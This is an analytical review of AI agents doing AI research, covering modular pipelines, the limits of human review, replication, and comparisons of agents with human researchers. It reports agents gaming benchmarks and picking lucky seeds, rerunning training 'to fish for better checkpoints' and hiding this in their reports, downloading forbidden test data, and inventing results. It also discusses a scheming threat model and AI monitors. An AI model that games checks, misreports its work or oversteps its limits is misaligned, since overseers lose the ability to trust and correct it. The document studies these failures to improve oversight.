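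Lange and colleagues' ablations on the same task give more evidence about sharing work than about review. Two parallel workers matched one worker's best score in less than half the time, while four did no better than two. Sharing results between workers sped up progress but didn't significantly improve the final score across three runs. Lange and colleagues did remove the AI critics from a separate part of the system that draws diagrams. Without the critics, its score fell from 37.5 to 31.8, on a scale where human diagrams score 50, and the work took about half as long.

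People still did a lot of checking when Lange and colleagues used an early version to help write a conference paper. They confirmed that the code tested the stated hypotheses, removed citations that didn't support the claims, and changed "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with" where two methods had similar results. Before submission they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. The conference accepted the paper, though one of three reviewers recommended a weak rejection.

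Other designs vary how often the reviewer is used and how much power it has. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that switches off its AI reviewer while the agent explores a dataset and switches it on when the agent tests a specific hypothesis. This avoids criticising ideas the agent may soon drop, but leaves the early choice of direction unchecked. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person approves the instructions at the start, one AI agent later criticises the proposed questions, and another reviews the draft. The research agent decides which criticisms of its questions to accept, so the question review is advisory. The draft reviewer runs on a different company's model from the research agent, which may make it less likely to share the same blind spots.

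### What makes a pipeline modular

A pipeline is modular if someone can change or check one part without having to understand all the others. Each stage has to accept and produce things in a fixed format, and the system has to save the exact version of the data and settings behind every result. RSI-Master does this by storing each experiment as

z = (θ_in, a, θ_out, e)

where θ_in is the model's weights before the experiment, a is the action taken, including its data and settings, θ_out is the resulting weights, and e is the evidence, such as test scores and reviews. Each experiment links to the one that produced its starting weights. Agents can add evidence to a record but can't delete it, so a reviewer can trace any score back to the original model.

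This history can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the score. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a competing system achieved a real gain in its medical score by copying someone else's improvement. It mixed in weights from the developer's own trained model, which made up 20% of the result.

The fixed tools also restrict what agents can do. When Du and colleagues gave them to two general coding agents, the share of submissions that broke the rules fell from 8.2% to 4.7% for Claude Code and from 32.9% to 10.5% for Codex. Claude Code's average score rose from 43.7 to 51.3, while Codex's barely changed. RSI-Master itself had no recorded violations. An AI model searched for violations and people rechecked only the ones it found, so the real rates may be higher.

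Modular experiments usually change one thing at a time, so that a difference in score has one likely cause. This can mislead when changes affect each other. Suppose the sycophancy baseline scores 52%, change A raises it to 55%, change B raises it to 54%, and both together score 53%. The interaction is

score with both − score with A − score with B + baseline = 53 − 55 − 54 + 52 = −4

Separate tests would predict 57%, four points too high. Lange and colleagues' system partly avoids this error by removing one component at a time from the finished program. In this example, removing A would raise the score from 53% to 54%, so the researcher would learn that A lowers the score when B is present. Testing every combination is more thorough, but the number of combinations doubles with each on-or-off change, so five changes require 32 tests.

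A fixed interface stops working when the research question changes. Lange and colleagues' conference project began with image classification. When it moved to reinforcement learning, people transferred the code, prepared the new environments and added a requirement to the rubric. The agent could then continue within the new limits. The system can also draft a task from a written brief, but this may fail on larger tasks. The researchers prepared the five tasks in their main comparison by hand.

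Not letting the worker edit the evaluation prevents cheating, but it also prevents repairs. In the sycophancy experiment, the fault was in the evaluation script. A worker that isn't allowed to edit the script could notice that every model gets nearly the same score, but couldn't fix the fault. If it could edit the script freely, it could also make the test easier. A person should therefore approve changes to the evaluation, even if nobody approves individual runs. These changes should be much rarer than training runs, and each one affects every later comparison.

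### How much the leading labs delegate

The leading labs' own figures are less detailed than these system descriptions, and they measure different things. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, so agents completed roughly one change in eight without that help. The figure doesn't account for the size of the changes, so a day's work with one human correction counts the same as a ten-line edit that a person and an agent wrote together.

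Google has also given agents much larger tasks. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run in which the model looked for ways to speed up existing software, which had nearly 17,000 unit tests to catch mistakes. Engineers reviewed the results afterwards, adopting two optimisations and rejecting four. The adopted changes cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the software load 21% faster.

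One review at the end was enough there because the engineers could keep the good changes and discard the rest. In a chain of experiments, rejecting an early result may invalidate the runs that built on it. Software speed is also easier to measure than whether a model has become less sycophantic.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents at the company complete some tasks that would take a person a few days, but people often step in even on tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher can therefore assign a much longer task than the agent could finish alone if she is available to help.

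Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers directing and reviewing while Claude writes much of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. At that volume, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need eight hours to review it with the same care.

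METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measured rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

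Readers outside the two organisations can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge which is right.

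Even a precise estimate of the acceleration would reveal little about the size of the tasks people delegate. If agents did half the work almost instantly, research would go about twice as fast, whether that half was a hundred one-hour tasks or two fifty-hour tasks.

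## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

A human check helps only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Suppose an agent returns a finished sycophancy experiment, and the reviewer has fifteen minutes each to examine the code change, the logs, the score and the conclusion.

| What she reviews | What fifteen minutes can show | A fault that can get past her |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Whether each edit does what its description promises | Reworded test questions end up in the training set |
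| Logs | Whether the run finished, and how the loss moved | Failed requests count as wrong answers |
| Score | Its size, margin of error and number of seeds | The agent picked the best of twenty attempts by test score |
| Conclusion | Whether the wording fits the numbers | "No effect", when the test was too small to find one |

The agent might write ten versions of each question to give the model more varied practice, then shuffle them all and set aside a fifth for testing. Both steps are standard and neither contains a bug, but together they put a reworded version of almost every test question in the training set, so the model can score well by remembering answers. A search for exact duplicates won't find the overlap. To catch it, the reviewer has to consider the two steps together, though the agent may have written them days apart.

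A log contains only what someone decided to record. If the evaluation calls a model over a network and some requests fail, the script may store empty replies and mark them wrong, which makes the model look worse than it is. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents that plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A server returns these errors when it gets too many requests.

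When a score misleads a reviewer, it is usually because of results the reviewer isn't shown. If scores have a standard deviation of three points across seeds and the agent tries twenty variants that have no effect, the best score will be, on average, 5.6 points above the true mean. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found this kind of selection in two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers. The step that chose which experiments to report had access to the test results, and it favoured experiments with high test scores even when their training or validation results were weak.

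An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. For the one-point gain in the sycophancy experiment, the 95% interval runs from about −3.4 to 5.4 points if the two models disagree on a tenth of the questions. The agent can report that it found no clear improvement, but it would be a mistake to report that the method doesn't work. According to Maier, 68% of 552 abstracts with null results contained this kind of mistake.

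### How many faults people find

Software teams have formally inspected code since the 1970s, when Michael Fagan introduced the practice at IBM. The usual advice is to keep changes small and review sessions short. Reviewing an agent's research is harder because the reviewer has to compare the code with a written account of what the agent did.

*DiscoveryAgent* includes a small test of how well human reviewers catch errors. The researchers took an AI-written paper about a protein-modelling project and planted 36 errors in it, each misrepresenting the code or the logs. They left out easy errors and ones that nobody could reasonably find in the time. Eight people had an hour each to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code, and could search by keyword but not use AI. The other four also had the project's full records and an AI agent that could search them.

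The first four reviewers reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The other four, who had an AI assistant, reported 33, of which 14 matched. Each of these four found 3.5 different planted errors on average, only about a tenth of the total.

Some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults, since an AI wrote the paper. The groups were tiny and differed in two ways, so the test can't separate the value of the records from the value of the assistant. Because the researchers removed the easy errors, the test also doesn't measure how often reviewers catch ordinary mistakes. It is still a reason not to assume that someone has checked an experiment just because the code was available.

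Large changes make the problem worse. At an illustrative pace of five lines a minute, the reviewer reads 75 lines in her fifteen minutes. If the change has 600 lines and she picks which to read at random, she has a one-in-eight chance of reading any particular faulty line. To spot the reworded-question leak she has to read two separate passages, and the chance of that is about one in 64. She would do better by starting with the riskiest parts, but she has to know which they are. She could read all of a 75-line change. Fatigue probably matters too. Someone on her tenth review of the day would probably find less than the people in the test, who had an hour for one paper.

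Starting from an AI-written review doesn't clearly help a human reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given such reviews found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Reviewers are also at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that developers accept AI suggestions easily at first but eventually keep only 52% of them.

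People can also be biased against a language model's work. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. When participants learned that a language model had written the fix they had picked, they tended to switch to the human-written one, whatever its technical merit. The experiment measured preference, not the ability to find faults, but it suggests that reviewers should judge work before learning who wrote it.

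### Opening the files

Luo and colleagues also built an AI auditor to look for the faults they had studied. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives the same group's later figures, which are 53.7% and 81.5%.

A larger study found the same problem in complete papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer-science papers across 13 topics. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave the papers by one agent, Claude Code, an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Other AI reviewers, which could also open the code and logs, scored the three agents' papers 0.4 to 0.9 points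 lower on average.

The two kinds of review used different reviewers and instructions, so that drop can't be attributed to the files alone. The first reviewer was also a poor judge. Its scores for accepted and rejected human papers differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores for the same papers differed by 1.52.

The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. For every paper, two of them compared the manuscript with the files behind it.

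| Agent | Paper doesn't match its files | Experiments too limited | Work departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 82% | 33% |

A careful reader can often spot limited experiments from the paper alone, for example when it reports one small dataset and a single seed. Codex often explicitly described its work as a pilot study. But a reader can't identify an invented number without checking the results file, and a missing comparison looks deliberate unless the reader has seen the plan that included it.

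Those agents used models from early 2026. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents, including newer ones, on open problems drawn from 15 papers, and failed a submission if it broke any of a list of integrity requirements. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of the 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. This test is stricter than comparing numbers with files, but the results give little reason to skip that comparison, even with the best agent.

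A person also can't leave the comparison entirely to AI reviewers. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), the results supplied with a manuscript all ended in the same decimal digits, an obvious sign to a human reader that someone had made them up. Of the combinations of model and software tested, only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 noticed, while the others mostly reported smaller flaws.

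### Running the code

A reviewer who has the files can also run them. The largest test of this comes from the project Maier describes, which produced a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and supplied the hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies trained or probed language models small enough for others to repeat the work.

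One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text of each paper. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions acknowledged the limitation. An editor would have learned almost nothing from the objection about whether the flaw was still there.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor who had acted on every major criticism and ignored every minor one would have been wrong about 103 of the 276.

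Reading the code also found faults quickly. When the referees were offline, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within fifteen minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without the leaked answers, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

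A human reviewer would take longer and cost far more. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or about four cents each. At $150 an hour, four cents buys about one second of a reviewer's time. It makes sense to have agents turn every objection into a script and show the person only the objections that change the result.

Running the code is less help in checking the conclusion. It can confirm that the score was 53%, but someone still has to decide what that score means. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions, and Epoch AI found overstated write-ups in its own test of research agents.

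### Reading a night's work

Review becomes harder when there are hundreds of results. Suppose five agents work on sycophancy overnight and submit 200 methods, each scored on a hidden test. In the morning, the reviewer sees a graph of the best score so far, which climbs in steps and looks like steady progress.

That graph could mean that the agents found better methods. It could also mean that one agent noticed the score is noisy and resubmitted nearly the same method until it got a lucky score, while another copied the leading submission and changed a detail. The submission titles may not help a reviewer tell which happened, because agents that have worked on something for hours tend to describe it in shorthand that an outsider can't follow.

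If the reviewer has another agent search the logs, it will answer only the questions she thinks to ask. If she has decided that the run failed, she may never find the hour in which one agent did something useful. She can also ask the agents what they were trying to do, but an agent may tailor its answer to what it thinks she wants, so she should compare the answer with what it submitted. Software that groups near-identical submissions before she looks would help. If the 200 submissions turn out to be 15 methods with small variations, she can review all 15 methods and treat the remaining submissions as repeated draws from the same noisy test.

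### When every piece passes and the whole is wrong

Even good reviews of every piece may not be enough. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a new model is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

Bowkis and colleagues start from the premise that alignment research must eventually estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can safely find out by releasing a powerful model and watching what it does, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it about the new one. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one with no clear standard of success and on which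 human judgement is systematically flawed.

Some mistakes will therefore survive review of the individual studies. According to the same argument, the conclusion drawn from all the studies together can be wrong even when each study is sound. In its example, ten papers each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Some invented numbers show how much that matters. Say each study always clears a safe model and wrongly clears a scheming one a third of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten studies clear a scheming model about once in 59,000 cases. Now add a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every study clears the model whatever it is like. The chance that n studies all clear a scheming model is then

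s + (1 − s) × fⁿ

where s is the chance that the shared theory is wrong and f is the chance that one study fails by itself. With ten studies this comes to just over 5%. Someone who began with even odds that the model was scheming should still put the chance at 4.8% after ten clean results, while someone who treated the studies as independent would put it at 0.002%. A hundred more studies of the same kind would make no difference. The reviewers at the ten gates may all have been right to approve what they saw.

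Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be worse in AI research than in human research. Agents often share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They also produce more work than people can read carefully. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. In time, agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

They also expect agents to make "alien mistakes", unlike the ones reviewers know. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model being tested could see the name and realise it was being tested. A person would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer could easily miss it because the file name looks sensible.

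Studies of ordinary software give mixed evidence on whether AI mistakes look unfamiliar. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one analysis in which AI code shared common mistakes with human code, and another that identified ten bug patterns that differ from human ones. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security flaws. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that faults in how parts of a program connect made up over 56% of the defects in human-written Python, and that AI-written Python had a clearly different mix of defects.

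None of these comparisons measured whether reviewers miss more faults, and a different mix of faults doesn't imply that they do. Reviewers can also learn from a case like scheming_test.py and add file names to their checklist. Training on approval looks more worrying, because the next model learns not to show reviewers the faults they have learned to reject.

### What replication would catch

Science has always had flawed reviewers and has coped by repeating experiments. Repetition works for many of the faults described here, depending on what is repeated.

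| What someone repeats | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same code and seed | Invented numbers | Faults in the code |
| The same code with new seeds | A lucky run | Faults in the code |
| New code, written from the description | Most coding mistakes | A flaw in the test |
| A different test of the same claim | A flaw in the first test | An assumption that both tests share |

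Rerunning the experiment with the reworded questions would give the same inflated score. A second worker who wrote the code from scratch might divide the questions before rewording them, and the gain would disappear. But a copy of the same model could easily reword them first too. Maier notes that agents built on the same model families shared blind spots.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers have the same blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, together they miss 4%. If half of each reviewer's misses are faults that neither can detect, together they miss about 11%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spots cannot bring that below 10%.

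Bowkis and colleagues accept that repetition and later discoveries correct most errors in fields such as physics. They think alignment is different because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This is a strong reason not to rely on later correction for the final decision about deployment. The argument is weaker for the sycophancy experiment, because a wrong result in a two-billion-parameter model wastes only some computing and researchers can repeat the experiment within a week or so.

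So the argument against splitting is strongest at the step where people combine the evidence. Methods that break a hard judgement into easier ones, such as having two AI systems debate before a human judge, don't yet solve this, because each part produces a probability and someone still has to work out how far the parts depend on one another. The paper doesn't measure how often agents' research goes wrong in this way, and it acknowledges that many of their current errors are fairly easy to catch.

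### Making a piece easier to check

The person who assigns a subtask can do a good deal to make it checkable, mostly before the run starts. The simplest step is to have the agent write down what it expects and what would count as failure. For the sycophancy run, it might predict a gain of at least three points and no change on the political-opinion test, and define failure as a 95% interval entirely below three points. The interval from −3.4 to 5.4 meets neither standard, so the agent has to call the result inconclusive. The reviewer can check that in a minute, and the agent can't choose a more flattering standard after seeing the score.

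Tests with known answers can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. To detect leaked questions, the agent can give each original question a random answer, then write its ten versions, split them and train as before. The model can't learn anything from random answers that would help with new questions, so it should do no better than guessing. If it does much better, test questions have leaked into the training set, even though no two are worded alike. This takes one more half-hour run, or about $1.50 at the computing price used earlier. AI reviewers need such tests too. In the project Maier describes, all 21 text-only AI judges failed a simple check that compared real text with the same text with its words scrambled.

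*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends auditing samples of agents' reviews and publishing the error rate. The same would be useful for human reviewers, whom a supervisor can test by planting known faults in the work they receive. How much gates improve a long experiment depends largely on the reviewers' catch rate, but few teams are likely to know theirs. Measuring it takes a fair number of planted faults. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, while catching 40 out of 50 narrows the range to between 66% and 90%.

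Held-out data protects against picking the luckiest attempt. If the agent chooses among its twenty variants on one set of questions and someone scores the winner once on another, the 5.6 points of luck should disappear. This stops working if the agent can keep submitting to the second set or can find it elsewhere. The system in *DiscoveryAgent* downloaded held-out test data from the internet, although its instructions forbade this. An AI auditor traced the download to a particular round, and the researchers returned to an earlier saved state and redid the later work with tighter restrictions. They also excluded a competing system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers online.

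Finally, every number in a report can link to the file it came from. The agents in Maier's account kept such links for 1.92 million numbers, and when other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. *DiscoveryAgent* tested how much a project's records help an AI auditor find 25 altered claims among 50 from a report. The auditor was scored with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flagged claims that were altered. It scored 0.97 out of 1 with the records and 0.27 without them. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so without records the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

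Good organisation matters as much in review as in handoffs. In less orderly work from a general coding agent, all three auditors missed that someone had removed the report's warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. The evidence was still there, but it was spread over several experiments.

*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes ARATest, which expresses research claims as tests that software can run. The work found two errors in papers, and the papers' authors confirmed both. A claim that passes its test may still be wrong, because the test covers only what its writer thought to include.

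Links from claims to files can't reveal an experiment that no claim mentions. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor caught all 23 planted claims that cited a non-existent experiment, but only 22% of "orphan" experiments, apparently those that no claim refers to. An agent that ran the sycophancy method on five seeds and reported the best three would leave two orphans. Collins's proposed report of how many attempts the result took would reveal them if software compiled it from the job scheduler's records.

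## What agents achieved with and without a person steering

When agents have a fixed score to improve, they can now run the whole experiment loop for days without a person. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, for example, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on a small version of a problem that may arise with very capable AI: how people can train a model that knows more than they do.

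### Research with a score

A weak model with half a billion parameters stood in for the people. It labelled which of two chat replies was better, often wrongly, and a student model with four billion parameters had to learn from those labels. The score was the share of the gap in accuracy that the student recovered:

recovered gap = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

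Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, and computing and model use cost about $18,000.

The agents decided when to test an idea with little compute, analyse the data or train a model. In early trials, they often did worse when people prescribed the workflow. People did steer them in one way, by giving each agent a different research direction at the start. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student model on its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

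The agents also gamed the tests. In a mathematics version of the problem, they found that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could label answers without using the weak teacher. In a coding version, they identified which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups were more often right. They also picked random seeds that happened to score well. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the test.

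The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, since the agents could submit as often as they liked, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data, which the agents had not used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly.

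Chen and colleagues' study of August 2026, the source of the sycophancy example, covered ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and privacy violations. This time the researchers did cut the loop into short pieces. An agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with a file listing the methods it had tried and their scores. It proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted the code. The agent could train the model only after one AI monitor had checked the code against the rules and another had checked that it matched the paper. The paper was frozen before any results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards.

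This loop ran in subtasks of an hour or two, with written handoffs and an approval before each training run, but no person gave the approvals. On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Almost every result also improved in a separate audit, in which an AI system held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

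The rules banned training on test data or on answers from a stronger model, and a separate program did the scoring, so the agents never saw the test questions. The researchers gave the agents three to five tests for each failure. With only one, the improvement didn't generalise. A person who picks good tests at the start may therefore improve the result more than one who approves each run.

### Would people have done as well with 150 tries?

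Chen and colleagues took their human baseline from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas.

The obvious objection is that the agents had far more attempts. Thirty human ideas over seven problems is about four for each, while the agents had about 150. If a typical agent method were exactly as good as a typical human idea, and the scores varied equally, the best method on a given problem would still come from an agent 150 times in 154. The chance that agents would win on all seven problems is then

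(150 / 154.3)⁷ ≈ 0.82

The agents' wins on every problem are therefore weak evidence that they have better ideas. They also did not get ahead quickly. On the four problems where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea, or about 27 methods at roughly three an hour. If the agents' and humans' ideas were equally good, it would take about 16 methods on average, with a very wide spread.

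Each agent could build on what had already worked, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' methods are therefore not 150 separate guesses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and the upward bias from picking the best of many noisy results, and they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

The objection counts against the claim that agents are better researchers, but it matters less to someone deciding how to spend a budget. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. At the earlier figure of $6.40 per method, the same money pays for nearly 190 agent methods, not counting GPUs. In the April experiment, the two people would have cost $16,800 at the researcher's rate if they worked eight-hour days, about as much as the agents. People might match the agents if they ran as many experiments, but that would take them far more time and money.

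In the August study, Chen and colleagues also tested steering more directly. They started 30 runs from a human idea, which the agents had to implement faithfully before trying anything else, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although assigning different directions had helped a lot in April. The newer model used in August, Claude Opus 4.8, may explain the difference. The August agents also all began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have provided the variety that people had provided before. Neither study separates the effect of the model from that of the survey.

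### Two questions without a score

Much research has no score that settles whether an idea worked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research questions of this kind. Both came from papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resembles the data it received before.

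Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to produce a conference paper, with $3,000 in model credits, a separate GPU allowance, and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the result, since they had spent months on the same question.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except a bug in their own control software, which the researchers fixed. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. Another time, a new test seemed to overturn the paper's main finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

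The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. They thought the starting hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Their main complaints were about the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions, and writing that was very hard to follow. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs:

| Failure | What the agents did |
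|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what a good result requires | Rejected ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative response to flaws in the design | Added caveats and narrowed the claims |
| Little backtracking | Ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then kept to a negative result for the rest of the run |
| Poor sense of time and money | Stopped with more than half the model credits unspent |
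| Instruction drift | Exceeded the page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore |

The control software reset the agents' sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other. After each reset, the agent resumed from its files with a short summary of the error. The same failures appeared in both runs, so lost context was probably not their main cause.

### How one run went

The agent working on personas planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploration. It tested the first, saw some positive results, and dropped the other two without trying them. Its exploration ended after five hours.

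The agent hoped to show that traits trained into a model spread to behaviour outside the training. When an early test showed no sign of this, it built the paper around the negative result and replicated that result on models of several sizes. An AI reviewer gave the draft three out of ten, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer asked for. A comparison with a rival method with the same training budget then overturned the paper's main claim.

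The agent declared the paper finished even though its AI reviewer still did not accept it. Its final report listed things it would do with more time, so the researchers gave it another 24 hours. It spent nine of those hours testing a new method on three GPUs. The method failed, and the agent recorded the result and stopped, having used just over a third of its model credits.

The other agent explored into the second day but still committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. After its attempts to build a detector failed, it argued that no detector of that kind could work. Its grader called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The instructions may have encouraged this claim, because they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had no answer.

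The comparison has weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the AI reviewers in the agents' own review process, which had no such stake, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections.

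GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, failed in a similar way when it tried the question about tables with the same budget. It found a dataset with a real change in it, whereas Opus had mostly used artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly testing one hypothesis after another, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

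### A score is not always enough

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is an exception to the pattern these results suggest, that agents succeed when there is a number to improve and fail when there isn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one on fixed measures. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

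GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after a similar amount of training time, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure is 35% on a more generous reading, but its method slowed training. Even the small gain seems to have come from techniques Sol already had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described the new methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or that much of the work already existed. A person reading only the reports would have thought the agents had succeeded.

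This differs from what Kirgis and colleagues saw. Their agents began with ambitious claims and gave them up when the evidence was weak, and the logs showed no sign of hidden or distorted results. The difference may arise because Owen and Bye's agents were trying to raise a number, while an agent writing a paper can report a failed idea as a negative result. If so, the person checking the work should look for lucky gains when an agent is trying to raise a number, and for ideas dropped too early when it is writing a paper.

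Newer models that had probably read about SDPO in training did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method based on a partial version of SDPO without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the right idea and set out to implement SDPO, but abandoned it after several experiments went badly, either because the implementation was faulty or because the tests couldn't show the benefit.

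### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

Models have improved quickly on long tasks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by November it was around 40. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling rate changed by less than 10% across different ways of treating uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons themselves are much less certain. If the people who set the human times were consistently fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

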